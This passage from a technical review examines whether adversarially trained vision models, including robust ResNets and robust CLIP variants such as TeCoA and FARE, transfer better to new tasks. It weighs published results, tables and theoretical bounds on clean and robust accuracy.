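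The main CIFAR-10 results for AdvCL don't show whether the result holds for self-supervised models, because they compare AdvCL with other robust pretraining methods. A comparison with ordinary SimCLR would also have to account for AdvCL's extra training signal. AdvCL groups images using features from a separate network and treats the groups as labels. In the experiments, that network was trained on ImageNet, so AdvCL benefits indirectly from additional images, an advantage that a SimCLR model trained only on CIFAR-10 lacks.

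In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested their defence, ZePAD, on SVHN using encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 with eleven different methods. ZePAD raised average clean accuracy from 66.41% to 94.59%.

But ZePAD combines two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third trained only on unperturbed images from the target task, and gives more weight to whichever part is more confident. The third encoder could account for the entire gain, since Utrera and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 96.53% on SVHN without pretraining. When the target was CIFAR-10 itself, ZePAD improved average clean accuracy by only 0.23 points.

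Lei and colleagues also cite results for an earlier method, Gen-AF, which adversarially fine-tunes a pretrained encoder. It raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but reduced clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. This tests the effect of robustness on an encoder more directly, and the result is unfavourable. However, Gen-AF adds robustness after pretraining, so the result may not apply to encoders trained adversarially from the start.

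### Why zero-shot classification is a harsher test

CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ. Both turn their input into an embedding, a list of numbers of the same length. CLIP's developers trained them on 400 million pairs of images and texts, so that an image and a matching text get similar embeddings. To classify an image x, a user writes a short text t_k for each class, such as "a photo of a tulip". The model then picks the class whose text embedding has the smallest angle to the image embedding:

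$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_k\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

This is called zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled images from the target task.

Unlike fixed-feature transfer, zero-shot classification doesn't fit a new classifier to the changed features. Suppose image embeddings have only two numbers, (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and each class's text has the same embedding as its images. If fine-tuning swaps the two numbers in every image embedding, no information is lost and a new linear classifier can still label every image correctly, but zero-shot classification gets every image wrong.

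A new classifier can also partly make up for discarded detail by giving more weight to the remaining useful cues. In the terms of Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information, zero-shot classification allows only one prediction rule. Zero-shot accuracy can therefore drop either because the image features have lost information or because they no longer line up with the text, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

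### CLIP before and after adversarial fine-tuning

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced TeCoA, a method for making CLIP robust. The standard version continues training the image encoder on adversarially perturbed ImageNet photographs while keeping the text encoder fixed. It trains each photograph's embedding to be closer to the text embedding of its class name than to those of the other ImageNet classes. They report that average robust accuracy on ImageNet and 15 other datasets rose by more than 31 points.

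Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, argue that TeCoA distorts CLIP's treatment of classes outside ImageNet. The training only considers how images compare with ImageNet's class names, and nothing stops the embeddings from shifting relative to other words. Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text:

$$\min_\phi\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

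It trains the new encoder φ to give every perturbed image z nearly the same embedding that the original encoder φ_Org gave the unperturbed image xᵢ. An image's cosine similarity to any text provably changes by at most twice the distance its embedding moves, divided by the embedding's length. If an embedding moves by 5% of its length, no similarity changes by more than 0.1.

They applied both methods to a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, with two passes over ImageNet and ℓ∞ limits of 2/255 and 4/255. The next table gives clean accuracy, which is zero-shot on every dataset except ImageNet.

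| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 70.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 78.4 | 84.7 |
| Cars | 77.9 | 50.1 | 70.5 | 37.9 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 89.5 | 79.6 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 50.3 | 56.5 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 43.8 |
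| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| Aircraft | 31.8 | 14.0 | 26.7 | 11.8 | 22.0 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 51.8 | 70.6 | 38.4 | 58.1 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 87.9 | 80.1 | 85.5 | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 59.6 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| PCAM (tissue images) | 52.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Pets | 93.2 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 76.1 | 87.1 |
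| STL-10 (objects) | 99.3 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 93.4 | 96.0 |
| Average without ImageNet | 73.1 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The four robust CLIP models score higher than the original in only three of the 52 zero-shot comparisons, by at most 1.5 points. Robust ResNets gained on small images and on targets unlike ImageNet, but the robust CLIP models all lose 6 to 18 points on CIFAR-10, which has small images, and 36 to 44 points on satellite images, which are unlike ImageNet photographs.

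TeCoA loses far more accuracy on Cars, Flowers and Aircraft than on sketches of ImageNet's own classes. The loss of fine detail, the narrowing to ImageNet's class names, or both could explain this. FARE's results suggest that the class names matter a great deal. At a limit of 2/255, TeCoA loses 27.8 points on Cars and FARE only 7.4, and FARE is also more accurate on Cars images attacked within that limit (26.0% against 22.2%). On EuroSAT, however, FARE loses as much as TeCoA. Both methods use only ImageNet photographs for training, so perhaps neither does much to preserve the embeddings of satellite images.

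Robust CLIP image encoders also reduce clean performance when they supply the visual input to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped them into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else. LLaVA's average score on unperturbed images, across two captioning and two question-answering datasets, fell from 76.2 to 71.1 with FARE and 61.6 with TeCoA, both trained at 2/255. As in zero-shot classification, the rest of the system was still fitted to the original embeddings.

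### Robust fine-tuning and robust training from the start

Unlike Salman and colleagues' ResNets, the robust and original CLIP models differ in training data as well as robustness. The original was trained on varied image-text pairs, and each robust version is that model trained further on ImageNet alone. Fine-tuning a broadly trained model on one dataset can make it worse at other tasks, even without adversarial perturbations.

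In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) controlled for this by fine-tuning a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, once with unperturbed images and once with TeCoA at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255. They also tested their own method, PMG-AFT, which adds one penalty when the fine-tuned model's predictions for perturbed images differ from those of the original CLIP, and another when they differ from the fine-tuned model's predictions for the unperturbed images. The table gives clean zero-shot accuracy for seven datasets and an average over fourteen.

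| Dataset | Original CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | TeCoA | PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.52 | 88.67 | 66.79 | 83.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.50 | 58.78 | 41.01 | 58.39 |
| EuroSAT | 50.84 | 38.60 | 18.88 | 35.28 |
| Pets | 85.93 | 75.00 | 70.31 | 84.76 |
| Flowers | 48.82 | 41.60 | 36.13 | 42.96 |
| Cars | 55.27 | 37.10 | 37.89 | 48.24 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 55.25 | 46.61 | 47.01 | 56.41 |
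| Average of 14 datasets | 60.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

(The average leaves out TinyImageNet, which isn't a zero-shot test, and PCAM, where the published scores for TeCoA and PMG-AFT are identical to those for Cars and look like a copying error.)

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers performance by 6.2 points on average, and TeCoA lowers it by 14.4. More than two-fifths of TeCoA's loss could therefore come from narrowing unrelated to robustness. The proportion varies widely between datasets. On Cars and SUN397, ordinary fine-tuning lowers performance slightly more than TeCoA does. On CIFAR-10, it causes almost no loss while TeCoA loses 23 points, so the adversarial training seems to cause nearly all of that loss.

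The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the method used to make CLIP robust. Schlarmann and colleagues compared three versions of ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet against attacks of size 1/255: the original TeCoA model, their own TeCoA model with different training settings, and FARE. Against attacks of that size, the three have almost the same average zero-shot robust accuracy (38.2%, 38.2% and 38.0%), but their average clean accuracies are 50.3%, 53.1% and 60.5%, compared with 64.1% for the original CLIP. However, FARE is less robust than the TeCoA models when the attack is twice as large. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a later method with average robust accuracy 23.84 points higher than FARE's and clean accuracy 3.41 points lower.

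FARE and PMG-AFT both lose less clean accuracy by keeping the new model close to the original CLIP. For FARE, this also limits any possible improvement, because if its training loss reached zero on every image, the new encoder would give unperturbed images the same embeddings as before and clean accuracy would not change. FARE can therefore show how little clean accuracy is lost in making CLIP's existing features robust, but it is a poor test of whether adversarial training finds better ones.

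A closer parallel to the ResNet experiments would be a pair of CLIP models trained from scratch on the same image-text pairs, one with adversarial perturbations and one without. Testing both models zero-shot and with a linear classifier would show whether any drop in accuracy came from the image features or from their match with the text.

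## What produces the gain?

Adversarially trained networks may transfer better because of their robust features or because of a side effect of the training. A side effect is a serious possibility because adding random noise to the training images also improves transfer, and changing only the loss function of a standard network can shift its CIFAR-100 score by 20 points.

### Accuracy and robustness as separate effects

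Salman and colleagues proposed that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each help transfer when the other stays constant. To test the effect of accuracy, they compared their six additional architectures at ε = 3.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in target scores that a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy accounts for. Each value comes from six networks.

| Target dataset | R², standard | R², robust (ε = 3) |
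|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Cars | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Flowers | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Pets | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Accuracy predicted transfer better among robust networks than among standard ones on CIFAR-10, but worse on four of the seven datasets. Six points are too few to establish which pattern holds. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the standard networks' R² on CIFAR-10 runs from about 0.08 to 0.98, which includes the robust networks' 0.97. A single network can also change the result. On Flowers, the robust MNASNet scored 26.98% while the other five scored above 91%, and leaving it out raises R² from 0.38 to 0.88.

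Among the six robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better. Each extra point of ImageNet accuracy goes with about 0.10 more points of CIFAR-10 accuracy for robust networks and 0.12 for standard ones. But since all six robust networks have the same ε, this correlation can't show whether robustness helps.

Testing that half of the hypothesis requires networks with equal accuracy and different ε. Three of Salman and colleagues' main networks come close, with ImageNet accuracies of 69.79%, 70.43% and 69.67%. Their fixed-feature scores are:

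| Target dataset | ResNet-18, ε = 0 | ResNet-50, ε = 1 | WRN-50-4, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.69 | 41.83 | 40.88 |
| Birdsnap | 45.54 | 45.38 | 39.91 |
| Caltech-101 | 86.30 | 91.07 | 89.10 |
| Caltech-256 | 77.58 | 79.72 | 79.24 |
| Cars | 43.34 | 45.58 | 43.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.91 | 92.86 | 95.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.58 | 77.14 | 81.08 |
| DTD (textures) | 66.84 | 63.97 | 60.67 |
| Flowers | 90.80 | 89.70 | 86.96 |
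| Food | 59.96 | 62.86 | 60.48 |
| Pets | 89.55 | 87.84 | 86.75 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 51.74 | 51.88 | 52.21 |

If robustness helped at equal accuracy, the scores should rise from left to right. They rise on the two CIFAR datasets and on SUN397, where the total gain is half a point. They fall at each step on Birdsnap, textures, Flowers and Pets, and peak at ε = 1 on the other five datasets. So the hypothesis fits the CIFAR results but does not hold in general.

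Architecture also confounds the comparison. Raising ε lowers accuracy, so only a larger or better architecture can keep accuracy constant, and that architecture may transfer better regardless of robustness. The most robust network in the table is also by far the largest, so the falling scores are stronger evidence than the rising ones.

Salman and colleagues' finding about width raises the same problem. Making ResNet-50 four times as wide raises its fixed-feature score on all twelve datasets at ε = 3, by 0.5 to 4.2 points, but on only five with standard training. However, widening also adds 6.8 points of ImageNet accuracy at ε = 3 and only 2.1 with standard training, so accuracy alone could explain some of the difference. Much of the rest is probably because the widened network, WRN-50-4, is oddly weak with standard training.

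### What adversarial training penalises

Terzi and colleagues offer a more detailed mechanism, based on how strongly a network's features react to changes in the image. They treat the features z as slightly random, so that each image x gives a probability distribution p(z|x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this distribution moves when someone adds a perturbation δ to the image. It is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two distributions become easier to tell apart. For a small δ,

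$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}S\,\delta$$

The matrix S describes the sensitivity of the features at x. Its eigenvectors are directions in which the image can change, and each eigenvalue gives the strength of the features' reaction to a change in that direction. The worst perturbation of length ε points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Random Gaussian noise of the same typical length spreads over all n directions, where n is the number of input values. The two kinds of perturbation therefore cause changes of

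$$\text{worst case: }\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\lambda_1\qquad\qquad\text{random noise: }\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,S}{n}$$

The trace, tr S, is the sum of the eigenvalues, so tr S/n is their average. Adversarial training penalises the largest eigenvalue, while training with noise penalises only the average.

Suppose an image has 1,000 input values. The features react strongly to changes in one direction, with an eigenvalue of 10, and weakly to changes in the other 999, with eigenvalues of 0.01. With ε = 1, the worst-case penalty is 5 and the noise penalty is about 0.01. Reducing the largest eigenvalue from 10 to 1 lowers the penalty by 4.5 under adversarial training but by only 0.0045 under noise. If the strong reaction lowers the classification loss by 0.1, removing it reduces the total loss under adversarial training but increases it under noise. Adversarial training could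 therefore remove a predictive but non-robust feature that ordinary smoothing would leave in place.

Terzi and colleagues also argue that adversarial training reduces the information that the features carry about the image. In their formula, this information increases with the logarithm of the determinant of F, the average of S over all images. A determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues, so lowering the largest one doesn't always lower the determinant. If training changes a matrix's eigenvalues from 10 and 0.1 to 2 and 2, the largest eigenvalue falls by a factor of five, but the determinant rises from 1 to 4. By the formula, the information increases by one bit.

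A low enough cap on λ₁ does force the determinant down, and Terzi and colleagues also have some direct evidence. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that a related quantity, the information in the weights about the training data, falls as ε rises. They also checked whether adversarial training shrinks the network's weights, as a simple linear example suggested it should, but in real networks this happened only for ε above 1.

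### Features that are invertible but carry less information

Robust features also seem to preserve a lot of information about the image. To show this, researchers start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the network's features match those of a chosen photograph. With a robust network, the result looks much like the photograph, even when the photograph is unlike the training data. This seems to contradict the idea that robust features carry less information.

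Terzi and colleagues resolve the contradiction with a quantity called effective information. They add random noise to the network's weights, with more on the weights that matter least to the classification loss, and count only the information about the image that remains despite the noise.

For example, an image might consist of two numbers, a and b, both between 0 and 1, with features a and b/100. Anyone who knows this rule can recover both numbers exactly, so the features are invertible. If noise with a typical size of 0.05 is added to each feature, the error in a is about 0.05. But recovering b requires multiplying the second feature by 100, which gives an error of about 5, or five times b's range. The features still contain b, but their effective information is almost entirely about a.

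Terzi and colleagues visualise this by reconstructing images from the noisy network's features. They note that the surviving features are not always good. CIFAR-10, for instance, has little variety, and the colour green is closely tied to the class "frog".

The argument that invertible features transfer better is heuristic. If a new task depends on b, a linear classifier can in principle give the second feature a weight 100 times larger. Whether it does depends on the penalty on large weights, the number of target images and the optimiser. Terzi and colleagues call their reasoning an intuition and acknowledge that features can suit both the source task and image reconstruction without suiting the target task.

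They also argue that if a network's weights carry less information about the source dataset, its features should depend less on that dataset's peculiarities. But carrying less information can't be sufficient, because an untrained network carries none, and when Mudrakarta and colleagues used random filters instead of pretrained ones, accuracy was less than half as high.

The account's prediction that robust networks gain most on targets far from the source held up. But that prediction only requires standard features to specialise in the source task, so it would also hold if something other than robustness prevented the specialisation.

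### Random noise instead of an attacker

Utrera and colleagues tested whether the perturbations have to be adversarial. They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise and another with a single PGD step, both with an ℓ2 limit of 3, and compared them with the standard model and their usual twenty-step robust model.

The noise-trained network transferred better than the standard one on all six target datasets. The one-step network did better still, and the twenty-step network did slightly better than that. On ImageNet, the noise-trained network was 74.02% accurate and the one-step network 60.29%. Training with noise therefore produced part of the transfer gain while lowering ImageNet accuracy by about two points, compared with 16 to 18 points for training with attacks.

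Noise of length 3 can be much weaker than an attack of length 3. The noise spreads over every value in the image, so its typical component along any single direction is only about 0.008. By Terzi and colleagues' formulas, if the features react to only one direction, the noise penalises that reaction about as much as an attack with ε = 0.008 would, which is below the smallest ε that Salman and colleagues tried. If the features react equally to all directions, the noise and the attack are equally severe. A real network lies somewhere between these cases.

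The result has two possible explanations. Training with noise may make the network slightly robust, in which case robustness could explain its gain too. Utrera and colleagues cite earlier findings that training with Gaussian noise can improve adversarial robustness. Alternatively, both methods may help by teaching the network to rely less on faint, fine detail, which pixel noise tends to hide, and robustness to attack may not be needed. All six targets consist of tiny, enlarged images with little fine detail, so relying on it less would help there in any case.

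One could test these explanations by attacking the noise-trained network to measure its robust accuracy, then comparing its transfer performance with that of an adversarially trained network of equal robust accuracy. If the two transferred equally well, robustness would remain a good candidate for the cause. If the noise-trained network transferred better, something else about the noise would have to be helping.

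Utrera and colleagues downloaded the standard and twenty-step models but trained the noise and one-step models themselves, so other differences in training could partly explain the slight advantage of twenty steps over one. These differences could also partly explain the gain from noise, although that gain appeared on every target.

### Class separation

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* that changing a standard network's loss function can change its transfer scores by as much as adversarial training does. They trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine loss functions, tuning the settings for each loss. They then fitted regularised linear classifiers to the frozen features on eight target datasets. The table shows four of the loss functions.

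| Loss function | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birdsnap | Food | Cars | Average of 8 targets, all weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 92.4 | 76.9 | 55.4 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 91.6 | 75.2 | 53.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 89.9 | 71.3 | 45.4 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 82.2 | 56.3 | 21.8 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

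Softmax cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability slightly below one, and cosine softmax uses only the angle between an image's features and each class's weights. Squared error penalises the squared distance between the network's output and a fixed target.

Of the nine losses compared, the usual one gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy, but its frozen features were the best or tied for best on seven of the eight target datasets. On CIFAR-100, it beat squared error by 20.6 points, almost the same as the gap between Salman and colleagues' robust and standard networks. The two losses differed by only 0.2 points in ImageNet accuracy, and neither network was adversarially trained.

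Kornblith, Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to class separation, which is how tightly each class's features cluster relative to the distances between classes. Labradors are easier to tell from other breeds if all Labrador photographs have nearly identical features. But those features then contain little information about the dog's posture, its colour or the background, which another task might need. The choice of loss mainly affects the last third of the network, while the earlier layers remain very similar across losses. That helps explain why the average scores differ by at most 1.3 points after all the weights are fine-tuned on the target task.

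Adversarial training could help transfer by reducing class separation. Terzi and colleagues plotted the features of 512 images in two dimensions, using ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the classes overlapped more as ε increased. This is only suggestive, because such plots can distort distances. The explanation is also consistent with the broader pattern, in which robust networks are less accurate on the source task, do better with frozen features, and lose most of their lead once batch normalisation or all the weights can adapt. If it is right, the last layers of a robust network are less specialised in ImageNet's classes. The features wouldn't need to be more human-like, and their robustness wouldn't be what helps.

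However, the explanation fails to predict which targets benefit. Switching from the usual loss to cosine softmax lowers accuracy by 23.6 points on Cars, 12.6 on Food and 10.0 on Birdsnap, but only 2.5 on CIFAR-10. Reducing class separation should therefore help most on Cars and least on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 at ε = 3 instead improves greatly on CIFAR-10 and does worse on Cars, Food and Birdsnap.

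A loss of fine detail might hide the benefit on those three datasets. On Salman and colleagues' blurred images, the robust network did lead on all three, but by less than on CIFAR-10. Reduced class separation could contribute to the gain but is unlikely to be the whole cause. A direct test would compare robust and standard ImageNet networks with the same measured class separation.

### A provable gain in a linear model

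Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, prove that adversarial training can improve transfer in a simplified setting. There are T source tasks, each with n examples in two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An input in task t is a list of p numbers,

$$x=y\,\mu_t+\eta$$

where μₜ is the task's signal and η is random noise. The signals of all the tasks, including the target task, lie in one shared subspace with only r dimensions, where r is much smaller than p. Learning good features means finding this subspace, because the target task then requires estimating only r numbers instead of p.

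For each source task, standard training finds a weight vector β, of length at most 1, that points along the estimated signal μ̂ (the average of y times x). A singular value decomposition of the T weight vectors then estimates the shared subspace. Deng and colleagues show that without further assumptions about the tasks, this estimate is already close to the best any method can achieve, so adversarial training can't improve on it substantially.

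Their first theorem assumes that some tasks have much stronger signals than others. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε can lower the classifier's score for the correct label by ε times the length of β, so adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\|\beta\|_2\le 1}\;-\langle\beta,\hat\mu\rangle+\varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_2$$

Adversarial training gives the same β as standard training if μ̂ is longer than ε, and β = 0 if it is shorter. Suppose the strong tasks have signals of length 10, the weak ones have signals of length 1, and ε is 5. Adversarial training then leaves the strong tasks' weights unchanged and sets the weak ones to zero. This improves the estimate of the subspace because the weak tasks are the least reliable. If μ̂ has an error of length 0.1, the direction of a weak signal is off by up to about 0.1 radians, and that of a strong one by only 0.01. The theorem's bound on the error of the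 subspace shrinks by a factor equal to the strength of the strong signals, even though the adversarially trained classifiers are useless on the weak source tasks.

The second theorem uses an ℓ∞ limit and assumes sparsity, meaning that only about s of the p inputs carry any signal in a given task. The attacker can now lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\min_{\|\beta\|_2\le 1}\;-\langle\beta,\hat\mu\rangle+\varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_1$$

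The solution moves every entry of μ̂ towards zero by ε, sets entries with magnitude below ε to zero, and rescales the rest. With ε = 0.05, an estimate of (0.50, 0.03, −0.02) becomes (0.45, 0, 0) before rescaling. If the two small entries were only noise, removing them makes the estimate more accurate. Apart from a logarithmic factor, a term in the error bound that was proportional to √p becomes proportional to s, so the method helps when s² is much smaller than p.

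Neither theorem depends on the distinction between robust and useful non-robust features. In the first, the gain comes from ignoring weak tasks, and in the second from ignoring inputs that contain only noise. The sparsity assumption excludes features like Tsipras and colleagues' feature B, which was an average of 10,000 inputs that each carried a little signal. The term ε‖β‖₁ in the second objective is an ordinary ℓ1 penalty, which anyone can add without adversarial training. In this setting at least, adversarial training helps by acting as a regulariser.

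The theorem's assumptions also differ from the conditions of real image training. Deng and colleagues point out that natural images become sparse after certain transformations, but the theorem requires sparsity in the coordinates the attacker changes, and an ℓ∞ attacker changes pixel values. The source tasks in the model have separate classifiers until the final decomposition, while an ImageNet network learns 1,000 classes with mostly shared weights.

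Their experiments provide some evidence against one simple version of the regularisation explanation. They trained source models on 10% of ImageNet and retrained the last layer on CIFAR. Adversarial training with ε = 1 raised accuracy from 73.0% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.0% to 62.6% on CIFAR-100. They then added the other 90% of the images, with labels predicted by a network trained on the first 10%. Adversarial training still raised accuracy, from 78.8% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.4% to 69.5% on CIFAR-100.

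With ten times as many source images, the gain from adversarial training fell only from 9.8 to 9.0 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11.6 to 11.1 on CIFAR-100. It should have fallen much more if adversarial training helped mainly by preventing overfitting to scarce source data. The true gains may be smaller, because the baselines are low, as they are in Salman and colleagues' study, whose procedure Deng and colleagues followed. The experiments varied ε and the amount of source data but not signal strength or sparsity, so they don't show whether either theorem describes what happens in a real network.

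## Does the adapted model still rely on robust features?

A new classifier trained on a robust network's frozen features usually inherits some of the network's resistance to attack, though on some target tasks it inherits none. Fully fine-tuning the network on unperturbed images usually removes much of this resistance, but the accuracy gain can remain. The gain may therefore not depend on the adapted network still using robust features.

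### What robust accuracy can reveal

If robust features cause the transfer gain, the adapted model should still use them. One way to check is to measure its accuracy on adversarially perturbed target images (robust accuracy). High robust accuracy means that the model can classify with features that survive the attack. Low robust accuracy is harder to interpret, because the attack can change a strong non-robust feature enough to outweigh robust features the model still uses.

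Features A and B from Tsipras and colleagues' model illustrate this. A classifier that uses only A is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. B can be rescaled so that it averages 1 in the direction of the label on clean inputs and −1 under attack. If fine-tuning then adds twice B to the classifier's score, clean accuracy rises to 99.9% and robust accuracy falls to about 1%, even though A still contributes to every decision exactly as before.

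A further test could distinguish a network that has lost A from one that has added B. The experimenter would freeze the fine-tuned network and train a new linear classifier on its features, using perturbed images. If the network still has A, the new classifier can recover the 95%.

High robust accuracy can also be misleading, because the network may have learned robust features from the target data or the attack may be weak. When Shafahi and colleagues put five hidden layers on top of a standard ImageNet network's frozen features, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a PGD attack rose from 0% to 6.61%. They suspected that the loss had become too flat to guide PGD. An attack with a different loss function brought accuracy back to 0%.

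### Bounds for a linear layer on frozen features

Terzi and colleagues state in a lemma that a linear layer on top of frozen features can't raise a network's sensitivity to its input. In terms of the KL divergence that they use to measure sensitivity, with features z and predicted label y,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\big)\le\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

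The layer receives nothing but the features. If a perturbation barely changes their distribution, it barely changes the distribution of predicted labels.

The divergence measures how far the features move relative to the random noise that the theory assumes in them. A weight of 100 multiplies both the movement and the noise, so the divergence stays the same. But in an ordinary network, which has no such noise, that weight turns a change of 0.01 in a feature into a change of 1 in a class score. The lemma alone therefore doesn't guarantee robust accuracy.

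Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved bounds that take the weights into account. Let g(x) be the frozen features and W the weights of the linear layer, with one row Wₖ for each class. For the usual cross-entropy loss ℓ and n images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\ell(x_i+\delta)-\ell(x_i)\Big]\;\le\;2\,\max_k\|W_k\|_2\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

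The left side of the bound is the average rise in loss under attack. The last factor on the right, called the adversarial sensitivity score, is the average distance that the worst perturbation moves the features. The bound requires the last layer to be linear but makes no assumption about how the features were obtained. It holds for weights of any size, though it becomes weaker as they grow. In practice, penalising large weights cut the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46 for a CIFAR-100 network reused for CIFAR-10.

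A second theorem gives a guarantee for single images. The predicted class y can't change if the attack moves the features by no more than

$$\min_{j\ne y}\frac{|f(x)_y-f(x)_j|}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

where f(x)ⱼ is the score of class j. If the predicted class leads its only rival by 2 points and their weight vectors are 4 apart, the features can move by 0.5 without changing the label.

Nern and colleagues tested both results on two adversarially trained wide ResNets, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. They trained linear classifiers on top of these networks using unperturbed target images, including Intel Image's photographs of six kinds of scene. They then attacked the resulting models with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 network and 1/255 for the ImageNet network.

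| Source | Target | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 | 56.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
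| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 |

The bounds held every time but were loose. The first bound allowed a rise in loss 12 to 55 times larger than the attack produced, and the attack still failed on many images without a guarantee.

### Robust on ImageNet, fragile on the target

The ImageNet network's features are robust on ImageNet photographs but not on Fashion-MNIST. Its sensitivity score is 1.27 on the photographs and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. With the same frozen weights, a change of one brightness step per pixel reduces accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 87% to zero.

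Terzi and colleagues found that, with most weights frozen, a robust ImageNet network was more accurate than the standard one on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. But its features lose much or all of their robustness on these targets, which is a serious problem for the claim that the adapted model still relies on robust features. The network does stay robust on Intel Image, whose photographs look more like ImageNet's.

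However, the size of the loss depends on the details of the attack. Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images to 256 by 256 pixels and seem to have attacked the enlarged versions. If so, the attacker could change about 64 values for each value in the original image, which allows patterns finer than the original could contain.

Shafahi and colleagues found much more robustness in their ImageNet network. It was about 27% accurate on ImageNet under an ℓ∞ attack of 5/255. With a new last layer, it scored 22.7% on CIFAR-10 and 15.2% on CIFAR-100 under the same attack, while a standard network scored nearly zero on both. The CIFAR-10 score was higher than Nern and colleagues', even though the attack was five times as large. The networks differ in architecture and training, and the two groups may also have applied their attacks at different resolutions.

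### What happens when more layers change

To find out where robustness is located in a network, Shafahi and colleagues took robust wide ResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and divided them into 17 blocks. They reset the last block to random weights and retrained it on unperturbed images from the same dataset, then did the same with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on. The original networks had a robust accuracy of 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy rose slightly when only the last few blocks were retrained, then dropped suddenly as more were.

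The experiment shows that earlier layers supply much of the robustness and that clean training doesn't rebuild it. But resetting a block erases its robust features before retraining starts, whereas ordinary fine-tuning starts with those features and could preserve them.

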